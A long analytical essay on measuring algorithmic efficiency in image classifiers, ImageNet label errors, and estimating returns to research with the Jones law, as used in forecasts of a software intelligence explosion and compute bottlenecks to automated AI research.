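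The published figures allow a rough check on this. EVA-02 matched the original label on about 43,900 of the 48,114 images that Volkov and colleagues scored. At most about 42,600 of those matches can be on images whose original label is right, so the other 1,300 or more must be on the 4,150 images whose original label is wrong. EVA-02 therefore reproduced the mistaken label on at least 31% of those 4,150 images. Guessing among 1,000 categories could not achieve that, although some mistakes are ones that any classifier might make, such as confusing two nearly identical snakes.

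The new labels also have weaknesses. The annotators were not experts on animals, which make up many of the categories, and the models' suggestions may have influenced them. A second round of checking was still under way when Volkov and colleagues published. The new labels are probably much more accurate than the originals, but a difference of a few tenths of a point between two models is still not reliable.

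Harder test sets do not avoid label errors, because an image that every model gets wrong often has a wrong label. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines ImageNet-Hard, a set of 10,980 images that models tend to misclassify, half of them from ImageNet, and estimates that at least 36% of the labels are wrong. The paper matched some of these images to ones that raters had checked for Beyer and colleagues. Those raters had accepted none of the proposed labels for 39% of the matched images, compared with 6% of the whole validation set.

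### Gains on other image collections

Simon Kornblith and others retrained ImageNet networks on other classification datasets, in an experiment cited by Recht and colleagues. Networks with higher ImageNet scores usually did better on those datasets too, and the relationship was roughly linear. This suggests that the networks had not mainly learned the peculiarities of one test. Beyer and colleagues also note that designs and training methods that worked on ImageNet had often worked on other tasks.

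This is evidence that designers found generally useful methods, but it is weak evidence about test-set reuse, because researchers had already used those other datasets. The result is also an average across networks. Training recipes seem to carry over less well than designs, since Wightman and colleagues' retrained ResNet-50 made only small gains on five other datasets.

The rebuilt ImageNet test set has label errors too. Volkov and colleagues looked at images on which GPT-5.4 and another model, SigLIP2, gave the same answer. On the original photographs with corrected labels, that shared answer was wrong 4.74% of the time. On the rebuilt set, it disagreed with the label 11.15% of the time. They attribute the difference to wrong labels on at least 436 in 10,000 images. Because this is only a minimum, it doesn't show whether the rebuilt set's labels are better or worse than the originals. But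 it does mean that wrong labels account for a small part of each network's measured error on the new images.

### One early and one late network on the new scale

The results above can be applied to AlexNet and PNASNet, the least and most accurate networks in the earlier table. The middle column is Recht and colleagues' measurement. The last column subtracts 3.6 points, the average drop that Engstrom and colleagues could not explain, from each network's original accuracy. Their slope of about one justifies subtracting the same amount from both.

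| | Original set | Rebuilt set | Rebuilt set, corrected for vote noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's error | 43.5% | 56.0% | 47.1% |
| PNASNet's error | 17.1% | 27.8% | 20.7% |
| Improvement in points | 26.4 | 28.2 | 26.4 |
| Share of AlexNet's error removed | 61% | 50% | 56% |

PNASNet's lead over AlexNet, in percentage points of accuracy, is as large on the new images as on the old ones, or slightly larger. But the lead is a smaller share of AlexNet's error, because that error is higher on the new images.

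New test images affect each method of accounting differently. Hernandez and Brown count the operations needed to train a network to AlexNet's score. If the same line converts every network's old score into its new one, two networks that tie on the old images also tie on the new ones. Each network then needs the same number of epochs to match AlexNet as before, so the 44-fold gain and the 16-month doubling time don't change. Individual networks lie slightly off the line, but when accuracy is rising quickly, a small error in the score has little effect on the number of epochs needed. Even if EfficientNet-b0 had needed a fifth epoch to match AlexNet on new images, the doubling time would lengthen by less than a month.

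A shift of this kind also wouldn't change the shares of progress that Erdil and Besiroglu credit to compute, data and algorithms. If each gain in points is 11% larger on the new images, the points credited to each factor rise by 11% too.

Thompson and colleagues' regression uses the logarithm of the error, so the new scores do change it. On that scale, AlexNet and PNASNet are 25% closer together with the rebuilt set's scores and 12% closer with the corrected labels. If the whole regression line flattened by the same proportion, computation would grow with between the tenth and twelfth power of performance instead of the ninth. That range is still within the original confidence interval. Their estimate of the yearly effect of better methods would shrink in the same proportion. The 11-month doubling time would stay the same, because it depends on the ratio of that effect to the line's slope.

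These conversions can't be extended much beyond 2018. The straight line was fitted to classifiers with scores between 21% and 83%, and if it continued, a network with a perfect score on the original images would score only 90.8% on the new ones. Recht and colleagues found that a curve fitted better than the line. For the best recent networks, the corrected labels are a better guide.

| Step | Gain on original labels | Gain on new labels | Error removed, original | Error removed, new |
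|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 to EfficientNet-L2 | 2.75 points | 2.29 points | 21% | 19% |
| EfficientNet-L2 to EVA-02 | 1.51 points | 0.86 points | 15% | 9% |

Correcting the labels removes about a sixth of the first gain and over two fifths of the second. Any study that converts late gains on the original labels into equivalent compute would be wrong by more than these fractions suggest, because a small gain near maximum accuracy corresponds to a large increase in compute. At the rate Thompson and colleagues estimated, cutting error by 15% takes about 4.3 times as many operations, and cutting it by 9% takes about 2.4 times as many.

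Doubling times are most sensitive to label changes at very high accuracy targets. On the images that Volkov and colleagues scored, EfficientNet-L2 falls just short of a 90% target with the original labels and reaches it with the new ones. Changing the labels would therefore change which network first reached the target, and so the starting date and compute used to calculate the doubling time.

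## Estimating returns to research from the efficiency trend

A doubling time of nine months describes how fast methods improved, but not how much research the improvement took. The number of people working on image classifiers also rose steeply after 2012, so fast progress could mean that research was very productive or only that there was much more of it. Economists who study innovation distinguish these cases with a number called the returns to research, or r. When efficiency and research input both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Doubling research input eventually quadruples efficiency if r is 2, but raises it by only about 40% if r is 0.5.

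### The Jones law of motion

The definition comes from a formula that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call it the Jones law of motion and apply it to several kinds of software, including image classifiers:

growth rate of A = θ × A^−β × I^λ

A is efficiency, which for image classifiers is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given accuracy. I is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

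The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how past progress affects further progress. If β is above zero, each gain makes the next one harder to find.

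Suppose that A and I grow at constant rates, g_A and g_I. The left side of the law is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. A^−β shrinks at a rate of β × g_A and I^λ grows at a rate of λ × g_I, and these must cancel out:

β × g_A = λ × g_I, so r = λ ÷ β = g_A ÷ g_I

In steady growth, then, r can be calculated from two growth rates without knowing either exponent. For example, US productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, while a common measure of the country's research input grew by 5.15% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 0.27.

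The separate exponents matter when growth is not steady. Suppose β is 1 and efficiency is growing at 92% a year when the number of researchers stops growing. Efficiency will then rise by the same amount each year instead of the same proportion, taking 13 months to double and another 26 to double again.

Economists who study whether ideas are getting harder to find ask whether β is above zero. Besiroglu's dissertation asked this about machine learning models. The later estimate for vision can't be used to test it, because Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho allowed only positive values of β. Their central value is 0.99, with a range from 0.22 to 4.05, which covers anything from a mild slowdown to a severe one.

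### From a doubling time to r

The law uses continuous growth rates, which equal ln 2, or 0.693, divided by the doubling time in years. A doubling time of nine months, or 0.75 years, gives a rate of 0.92, or 92% a year, and sixteen months gives 52% a year. At these rates, efficiency multiplies each year by about 2.5 and 1.7, respectively.

Erdil and colleagues get an r of 1.45 for vision by simply dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research input. With efficiency doubling every nine months, this implies that their measure of research input grew at a continuous rate of about 64% a year, nearly doubling annually. The table divides the efficiency growth rates implied by several doubling times by that input growth rate. The shortest and longest doubling times are the ends of the interval around the nine-month figure.

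| Doubling time of efficiency | Growth rate of efficiency | r |
|---|---|---|
| 3.55 months | 234% a year | 3.7 |
| 9 months | 92% a year | 1.45 |
| 16 months | 52% a year | 0.82 |
| 25.4 months | 33% a year | 0.51 |

Replacing the nine-month figure with Hernandez and Brown's 16 months therefore lowers r from well above 1 to below 1. If the doubling time is wrong by some factor, r is wrong by the same factor.

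### Why the value 1 matters

An r of 1 is an important threshold in arguments about what would happen if AI systems did the research themselves. Suppose that a fixed stock of chips runs AI researchers and that better methods let the same chips run more of them. If efficiency doubles, so does the number of researchers. I is then proportional to A, and the law becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

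If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, each gain in efficiency makes the next one come faster. If r is below 1, gains come more and more slowly, and if r is exactly 1, they come at a constant pace. The table applies the law to the two central values from the previous table, assuming that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes a year.

| | r = 1.45 | r = 1 | r = 0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
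| Second | 9.7 months | 12 months | 14 months |
| Fifth | 5.1 months | 12 months | 22 months |
| Tenth | 1.7 months | 12 months | 49 months |

With an r of 1.45, efficiency doubles faster and faster, becoming infinite after about five years. That is impossible, so the law must fail before then. People who use it to study AI usually cap efficiency or add some other limit. Rapid acceleration of this kind, driven only by better methods, is called a software intelligence explosion.

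The threshold for r can be below 1. Erdil and colleagues also describe a whole economy in which better technology raises output, part of the output becomes new capital, and capital is the research input. Growth then accelerates if r plus the exponent on capital is more than 1, so with a typical exponent of 0.35, r must be above 0.65.

The vision figure doesn't fit this argument directly because image classifiers can't do research. People who use it assume that research effort would improve methods for AI systems that do research roughly as much as it improved methods for image classifiers. They also assume that more researchers can make progress without more chips for their experiments.

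### An estimate from one observation

For vision, Erdil and colleagues had one observation of efficiency, the nine-month doubling time from the fit to 124 networks. They applied it to the years 2012 to 2022, which implies that efficiency rose about 10,000-fold. They measured research input by counting the people who wrote papers tagged with both "computer vision" and "deep learning" in OpenAlex, a public database of research. If that count grew by 64% a year, it rose nearly 600-fold over the decade.

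The law has three unknowns, θ, β and λ, so determining them requires efficiency figures for at least four dates, and more if progress is partly random. Erdil and colleagues therefore used a Bayesian method.

1. They added a random term to the law, so that the same research effort can lead to more or less progress. The size of this term is a fourth unknown.
2. They chose priors for all four unknowns.
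3. For each combination of values, they calculated how probable the observed rise in efficiency would be, given the author counts.
4. They gave more weight to combinations that made the observed rise more probable, and read off the resulting distribution of r.

The priors on β and λ are half-Cauchy distributions, which allow only positive values and have a median of 1. Each puts a 5% chance on values below 0.08 and 5% on values above 12.7. Together they imply a median of 1 for r and a 90% interval from 0.027 to 37.5. After the update, r has a median of 1.44 and a 90% interval from 0.82 to 2.42.

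The researchers also estimated returns to research for three other kinds of software. Reinforcement learning trains programs by trial and error, and the researchers measured its efficiency by the number of trials needed. SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and linear programming solvers find the best plan under a set of constraints.

| Field | Period | Doubling time | r by simple division | Median r | 90% interval |
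|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

SAT solvers improved far more slowly than image classifiers but have a much higher r, because the number of researchers working on them grew by only about 8% a year. Their two-year doubling time is also a very rough estimate. It combines the two-year doubling of Moore's law with a statement that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware.

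Vision has the narrowest interval of the four, though it still includes 1. The 5th percentile is 0.82 and the 25th is 1.24, so under the model's assumptions the chance that r is below 1 is between 5% and 25%.

### What the priors contribute

Surprisingly, one observation narrows a range of three orders of magnitude to a factor of three, partly because of the prior on θ. The value of θ depends on the units of the other quantities, so Erdil and colleagues had to tie it to a time scale. They chose one that made the typical starting growth rate of efficiency equal to r times the growth rate of research input, as in the steady-growth formula, reasoning that efficiency and research input grow exponentially together in many fields.

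The model's prior already favored steady growth, under which the observed rates imply an r of 1.45, almost the same as the median of 1.44. For vision, the Bayesian method mainly adds an interval to the result of simple division and doesn't independently support that result.

The researchers warn that the choice of time scale strongly affects the results. With only one observation, the method tends to attribute progress much slower than the prior predicted to diminishing returns, which lowers r. They report results for only one time scale. The only other check on the vision figure is the comparison with simple division, which also assumes steady growth.

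The individual exponents remain very uncertain. For λ, the median is 1.41 and the interval runs from 0.29 to 6.02, a factor of about 20. The data are therefore compatible with extra researchers mostly hindering each other or helping each other a great deal.

The interval of 0.82 to 2.42 is also too narrow, because it treats the nine-month doubling time for efficiency as exact. That figure has a wide interval of its own, which by itself would move r between about 0.5 and 3.7, as the earlier table of doubling times shows. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals don't fully capture the uncertainty, and they call their conclusions tentative because they have too little data to tell whether the law itself fits.

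### The warning from computer chess

Chess gives a better test of the method because it has a long record of both efficiency and effort. Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of the playing strength of Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers update frequently, between 2013 and 2024. They converted gains in Elo, the standard rating scale for chess players, into computing time saved, counting about 99 points as a doubling of efficiency. For research input, they used the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out changes to the program.

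Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so simple division gives an r of 2.4. When the researchers fitted the law to the whole record, they got 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the fit is right, the first estimate was almost three times too high, and r is below 1 rather than above it.

The fitted exponents are 0.48 for β and 0.39 for λ. At an r of 0.83, steady growth in efficiency would be only 19% a year if tests grew by 23%. Stockfish was therefore improving nearly three times as fast as the fitted law could sustain. The law also gives the rate at which this pace should change:

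λ × g_I − β × g_A = 0.39 × 23% − 0.48 × 55% = about −17% a year

At Stockfish's average pace of improvement, its growth rate should therefore have been falling by about 17% a year. Simple division treats this temporary fast growth as permanent and attributes it to research productivity.

Erdil and colleagues show that simple division works well if research input rises continuously and λ is large. When λ is large, the most recent research matters most, so the starting point soon has little effect on measured growth. When λ is small, as in chess, old effort counts almost as much as new, and the effect of the starting point lasts for many years.

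The Stockfish record includes a sudden jump in 2020, when the program began to use a small neural network to judge positions. The researchers accounted for this with a random term that includes occasional large upward jumps. A model that allowed only small steps of progress could have given misleading exponents.

The researchers also used the chess data to test whether research input affects progress at all. A model with λ fixed at zero, in which progress doesn't depend on effort, fitted significantly worse (p = 0.004). They then fitted both models to the first 80% of the record and used them to predict the rest. The model that included effort made the later data about 16 times as probable. They still call the evidence weak, because they could not correct for the effect of progress on effort. For example, developers may run more tests when a line of work looks promising.

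When the researchers ran the same test on 66 yearly observations of the US economy, they could not rule out that λ is zero (p = 0.13). Productivity and research input rose together so closely that the 66 observations gave about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations would.

The single observation for vision is not enough to run this test, and the priors assume that λ is above zero. It is hard to believe that research had no effect on image classifiers, but effort probably followed success there too, since many researchers took up deep learning after AlexNet showed that it worked.

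### Steady growth after AlexNet

Steady growth is a doubtful assumption for image classification in 2012. AlexNet had just replaced hand-designed features with learned ones, and few people were working on this approach yet. The easiest improvements may have come first, as seems to have happened in chess, or progress may have started slowly and sped up as more people joined the field. The nine-month figure can't distinguish between these possibilities because its calculation assumes a constant rate of progress.

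The Jones law can show how much this matters. The next table assumes that over ten years research input grew by 64% a year and efficiency rose 10,000-fold, as the nine-month doubling time implies. It varies the initial growth rate of efficiency and solves for r with two values of λ, one of which, 0.4, is close to the value for chess.

| Growth of efficiency in 2012, compared with the ten-year average | r if λ = 1 | r if λ = 0.4 |
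|---|---|---|
| Half as fast | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| The same (steady growth) | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Twice as fast | 1.29 | 1.05 |

All six cases have the same average doubling time and the same growth in research input. If λ is 1, the starting point changes r by only about 15% in either direction. If λ is near the chess value, r can range from about 1 to 2.5, which covers most of the published interval.

If the easiest gains did come first, the true r is lower than 1.45. I think this is somewhat more likely than the opposite, mainly because of the evidence from chess. There is no good yearly record of efficiency on ImageNet to check it against, and Erdil and Besiroglu had too few networks to build one. Even a noisy record would have made it possible to fit the law to vision, as the later study did for chess.

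### Reuse in forecasts

The estimates were soon used in models of how AI will develop. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of the economic effects of AI, uses the Jones law for both software and hardware. It sets the returns to software research at about 1.25, citing the work of Erdil and colleagues and naming computer vision and computer chess as examples. That figure isn't among the published results, but it lies between the 0.83 for chess and the 1.44 for vision.

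The simulation also needs separate values for the exponents λ and β. The developers took a λ of 0.4 from chess, which had by far the best data, and divided it by 1.25 to get a β of 0.32. They used the chess value for hardware research too, although designing a chip has little in common with improving a chess program. GATE measures research input in dollars instead of people, and the developers assumed that doubling research spending much less than doubles the labour, so they multiplied λ by 0.35. This lowers λ to 0.14 and the returns to research to 0.14/0.32, or 0.44, compared with 1.25 when the input is measured in researchers.

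Users of *GATE* can change these settings, and can set β for software between 0.1 and 1. With a λ of 0.4, that corresponds to returns to researchers of between 0.4 and 4, a wider range than the published interval for vision.

The vision fit also informs the simulation's limit on how far software efficiency can rise. One of the developers' three rough arguments for this limit starts from the fitted rates of progress in vision and language, both about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, efficiency has risen about 10,000-fold since 2014, and the developers thought it more likely than not that it could rise by the same factor again. The default limit is 10,000.

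Tom Davidson's 2023 report on AI takeoff, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, uses the same approach to returns. Takeoff is the period in which AI would go from moderately useful to far more capable than people. The report came out before the survey by Erdil and colleagues, so it could not have used their interval. They cite it as an example of simple division, the method that went wrong for chess.

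The later work relies on the survey more directly. Eth and Davidson (2025) argued that a software intelligence explosion is plausible, largely by estimating the returns to software research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) built on that argument with a more detailed model of how much progress would speed up and how soon it would reach its limits. Davidson and Houlden write that both papers "draw heavily" on estimates by Besiroglu and others from 2024, apparently the same survey cited under its second author's name.

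Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, repeated the estimate for vision and reinforcement learning and added one for language models. They used the same database and a similar Bayesian method, with papers as the research input. All three central estimates were above 1, and the one for language models was the highest. Ho and Whitfill put little trust in them because the output in each case is an average growth rate, so they had to assume constant progress, and they call the evidence for that assumption quite weak.

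They also doubt that the law applies to automated research. Jones wrote it for an economy in which researchers and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, whereas in an intelligence explosion the number of AI researchers could grow by orders of magnitude in a few years. The law puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so with infinitely many researchers it predicts infinite progress in five minutes, even though experiments would still take time to run. It also ignores differences in researchers' ability, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers would match a much more capable one.

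The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. The vision and language rates come from similar equations with a constant yearly trend, fitted by overlapping groups of researchers. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted the vision equation and, with Ho, wrote the survey that used it to estimate r. Ho also helped fit the language equation and make the new estimates. A mistake in the shared approach, such as crediting methods with gains that came from longer training or better data, would raise r for both vision and language.

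For vision, the doubling time and r both depend on the ratio of the coefficient on the year to the coefficient on compute in the fit to 124 networks. If the coefficient on compute were twice as large and the coefficient on the year were unchanged, the doubling time would double to about 18 months and r would fall from 1.45 to about 0.73. The top of the published interval for the compute coefficient is only about one and a half times the estimate, so random error alone probably wouldn't make the estimate too low by a factor of two. The kind of selection that Whitfill described for language models could, if it also affected vision.

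Ho and Whitfill think further statistical work on existing data would add little and experiments would add more. They suggest, for example, giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group improves the methods. Image classification would be a fairly cheap place to try this, since by 2020 training a model to ResNet-50's accuracy cost under $10. The results would not show how research responds to effort in much larger training runs.

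## How the estimate of returns depends on what is measured

For image classifiers, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input, so it can be no more certain than either rate. It also equals the doubling time of research input divided by the doubling time of efficiency. Efficiency doubled about every nine months and the number of authors, a measure of research input, about every 13 months, so simple division gives an r of about 1.45 for vision. An r above 1 means that efficiency doubles faster than research input.

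### Combinations of output and input

The estimate of r varies about sevenfold across the interval around the nine-month figure, and the choice of input widens the range further. The grid below uses three inputs with documented growth rates, which are all converted to continuous rates.

- The number of people writing deep learning papers on computer vision grew by about 64% a year from 2012 to 2022.
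- Staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2025, according to estimates listed in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Tripling is a continuous rate of 110%.
- The compute used to train notable AI systems of all kinds doubled every 5.7 months from 2010 to 2022, by Sevilla and colleagues' count, which is 146% a year.

| Doubling time of efficiency | r, input = authors | r, input = company staff | r, input = training compute |
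|---|---|---|---|
| 3.55 months | 3.7 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 9 months | 1.45 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| 16 months | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| 25.4 months | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Only four of the twelve cells have r above 1. Three of them use the fastest doubling time in the interval, and the fourth uses the nine-month figure with authors as the input. With Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time, r is below 1 in every column.

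Some cells are more plausible than others, because the ends of the interval are much less likely than the middle and only the author count comes from research on vision. The last column would be right only if research were entirely computing. Some of the research was computing, so the right answer for vision probably lies between the first and last columns.

### Who counts as a researcher

The author count depends on how broadly the field is defined. Erdil and colleagues warn that a narrow measure of input often grows much faster than a broad one, because it starts from a lower base. Their example is chess, where one could count only the people who work on the best engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs.

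The count of vision researchers includes only people who published deep learning papers, and few such papers existed in 2012. Someone who switched to neural networks after years of work on hand-designed features therefore counts as new research effort. A count of everyone in computer vision would have grown more slowly and given a higher r. If it had grown by a hypothetical 20% a year, r would be 4.6.

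The best input measure is the one that best predicts progress, but identifying it takes a long series of efficiency measurements, and vision has only one average rate. Even where better data existed, Erdil and colleagues often found that no input measure predicted progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect.

A head count also gives every author equal weight. A field that grows several hundredfold in ten years takes in many beginners. If they contribute less than the people who were there at the start, effective research effort grew more slowly than the head count, and the true r is higher.

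### Computing as part of research

An author count also leaves out the machines that researchers use. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated how much computing and researchers each contribute to progress in vision. They collected 151 networks published between 2012 and 2021 for two tasks, image classification on ImageNet and object detection on a collection called MS COCO. Their equation resembles the Jones law, with research input split in two:

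rate of improvement = constant × A^(θ−1) × S^γ × C^β

Here A is the existing stock of methods, S is the number and skill of researchers ("human capital"), and C is compute. The exponent θ measures the effect of past progress, and γ and β are the percentage increases in the rate of progress when S and C, respectively, rise by 1%.

1. They measured each network's improvement over the older networks that papers of the time used for comparison. They expressed it in log-odds so that gains near 100% accuracy would not look too small.
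2. They estimated the compute of each network's training run.
3. They estimated human capital from the authors' earlier publications, citations, institutions and grants.
4. They compared networks from the same year, on the assumption that everyone that year could draw on the same published methods.

For the third step, Besiroglu and colleagues trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers to predict each paper's later citations and the standing of the journal or conference that published it. They designed the network to compress what it learned about a paper's authors into one number, which they used as the measure of human capital. On 4,081 other papers, this number predicted more than 55% of the variation in each outcome, four to five times as much as common measures such as the authors' past citations. However, it still measures what gets cited, which may differ from what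 advances a field.

| Task | Networks | Speed-up from 1% more compute | Speed-up from 1% more human capital | Compute's implied share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 96 | 0.11–0.14% | 0.25–0.35% | 29–31% |
| Object detection | 40 | 0.25% | 0.32–0.35% | 41–44% |
| Both | 136 | 0.15–0.18% | 0.28–0.30% | 34–37% |

The ranges come from versions of the equation with and without a time trend. The last column is β ÷ (β + γ), the share of its budget that a research group would spend on computing if it put each dollar where it helped most. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that equipment accounts for under 20% of research spending in most fields of American science and engineering. In universities, the share was about 6% across these fields in 2020 and about 4% across all subjects. They conclude that deep learning research depends much more on capital than other research.

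The estimates changed little when a few networks were dropped at random or when networks were compared over six or 18 months instead of a year. A more serious problem is that the estimates measure output by accuracy, and a larger network usually scores higher even if its designers have discovered nothing. Part of the effect of compute in the table is therefore ordinary scaling rather than help with research, which makes the implied share too high. The compute figures also leave out trial runs, which could bias the estimates in either direction.

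### Weighting the inputs by spending

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a rule for combining the inputs into one growth rate. It covers researchers, compute for experiments, and inference compute for AI systems that help with the research:

growth of research effort = sum of (share of spending × growth rate) over all inputs

Budget shares work as weights because a company that spends its money well gets the same amount of extra research from the last dollar spent on each input. If one input gave more, the company would shift money to it. A 1% increase in an input therefore raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of the budget. A company that judges badly will have the wrong shares, but they still show what it believed each input was worth. Growth in research effort can also be estimated by subtracting the growth of prices from the growth of total research spending.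 This is hard because no existing price index suits AI research, where computing gets cheaper quickly and salaries don't.

The rule can be applied to vision if experiment compute grew as fast as Sevilla and colleagues' training compute, at 146% a year. That is an assumption, since no one has recorded how much compute vision researchers used for experiments. Inference can be left out because AI systems did little of the research before 2022. For a compute share of 31%, research effort grew by

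0.31 × 146% + 0.69 × 64% = 89% a year

and r is 92% ÷ 89%, or 1.04. The table repeats the sum for other shares.

| Compute's share of spending | Growth of research effort | r | r × researchers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64% | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 15% | 76% | 1.21 | 1.03 |
| 31% | 89% | 1.04 | 0.71 |
| 44% | 100% | 0.93 | 0.52 |

Adding a fast-growing input to the measure of research effort lowers r, because the same progress is then attributed to more effort. It also raises the r needed for automated research to accelerate progress. The argument for acceleration assumes that the stock of chips stays fixed and better methods multiply only the AI researchers. If researchers account for 69% of research effort, doubling their number raises effort by only 61%. Progress then accelerates only if r multiplied by the researchers' share is above 1, as in the last column. For vision, this product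 is below 1 at any compute share above about 16%.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

This calculation assumes that researchers and compute can replace each other to a moderate degree. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily they can do so. If salaries rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, and companies respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what different elasticities imply when AI systems can do all the research and the stock of chips is fixed.

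| Elasticity of substitution | Progress accelerates if |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r × researchers' share is above 1 |
| Below 1 | each discovery makes the next one easier to find |

If the elasticity is below 1, extra researchers eventually have too little compute to test their ideas, so adding more stops helping. Whitfill and Wu find the remaining condition fairly implausible because, if it held, a fixed number of human researchers would also produce ever faster progress. For vision, an r of 1.04 would barely meet the condition in the top row of the table and would not meet those in the other rows.

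There are reasonable arguments for both high and low elasticities of substitution between labour and compute. More researchers can design experiments better, choose them more carefully and learn more from small ones, so labour can replace compute. But researchers eventually have to test an idea at full size, and extra labour cannot replace the compute for that test.

Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily researchers and compute can replace each other, using 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They first compared compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the rental price of GPUs. This gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would mean that researchers and compute are easy to exchange. When they replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, the estimate was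 −0.10. That is statistically indistinguishable from zero and means that researchers can hardly replace experiments.

The two estimates differ because raw compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages as models grew. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between them. The raw-compute estimate uses better data, but it changed when they added training compute to the regression, which should have had no effect.

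The version with full-size experiments lacks yearly figures for research compute, so Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. The size of the ratio doesn't affect the estimate, because a constant drops out of a regression on logarithms. But a constant ratio means the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if it did. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, which probably explains much of its very close fit (98% of the variance).

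Besiroglu and colleagues estimated values close to 1 for the elasticity in vision, which supports the middle row of the table. However, their method uses an approximation that works best near 1 and could miss a value far from it.

Later work has not settled the dispute. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence mixed. They accept that if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data rule out an explosion driven by software alone. They consider it unclear whether experiments must grow this fast, and say that settling the question will take more data. Small runs may show little about what works at the largest scale, but researchers can already extrapolate from very small ones and may get better at it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes experiment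 compute as a possible bottleneck but leaves it out of its model.

Results from small-scale tests sometimes hold at larger scale and sometimes do not. Zoph and colleagues searched for a design using the tiny images of CIFAR-10, and the one they found also did well on ImageNet. But Dosovitskiy and colleagues' small Transformer did worse than a ResNet-50 when both trained on nine million images and better when both trained on 90 million, so the smaller test alone would have led them to reject it.

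*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive. A less expensive option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If they expect a small speedup from doubling either one alone but a large speedup from doubling both, researchers and compute can't easily replace each other.

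### Other choices that move r

Several measurement problems covered in earlier comparisons also affect r, mostly through the growth rate of efficiency.

| What the estimate does | Effect on r | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves search and tuning compute out of research input | Too high, if this compute grew faster than the number of authors | Research effort grew more than the count shows |
| Leaves search and tuning compute out of the cost of reaching an accuracy | Unclear | Searches add hidden costs, but newer methods need fewer trial runs |
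| Counts pretraining images but not their quality or labels | Too high | Better images look like better methods |
| Uses scores on the original ImageNet validation set | Almost none at AlexNet's accuracy, slightly too high near the record | The best networks learned some of the labelling mistakes |
| Measures only the cost of matching accuracy already reached | Too low | The first network to reach an accuracy gets no credit |
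| Combines gains from small and large training runs | Too high for a group whose compute is fixed | Some methods help more as compute grows |

Search compute belongs in the first or the second row, but not both, because including it in both research input and the finished network's compute would count the same operations twice.

With the author count as input, r would fall from 1.45 to 1 only if 31% of the measured growth in efficiency were spurious. Better images could plausibly account for part of that, but no one has measured how much. Erdil and Besiroglu's halving times at fixed accuracy give a higher r. They fall from 7.7 months at 60% accuracy to 5.4 months at 84%, and dividing the 13-month doubling time of the author count by them gives r values of 1.7 and 2.4. The difference depends on a coefficient that may be zero, so it is weak evidence that r is higher at harder targets.

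### From vision to language models

Most AI research at the largest companies now concerns language models, and the vision estimate is relevant to that research only if the returns to research are similar in both fields. Efficiency has at least grown at rates of the same order of magnitude in the two fields.

To get r for language models, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* divides a threefold yearly gain in pretraining efficiency by threefold yearly growth in research input. It uses threefold growth for both staff and experiment compute, so their weights don't affect the result. The next table uses the same input growth with other rates of efficiency gain. Two of these are rates the paper cites for the whole training process, the lower from Whitfill and two colleagues and the higher from Anson Ho of Epoch AI.

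| Efficiency gain | Per year | r if research input triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| Small language models (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.5x | 0.37 |
| Largest language models (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.5x | 0.83 |
| Image classifiers (Erdil and Besiroglu) | 2.5x | 0.84 |
| Pretraining of language models (*Algorithmic progress in language models*) | 3x | 1.0 |
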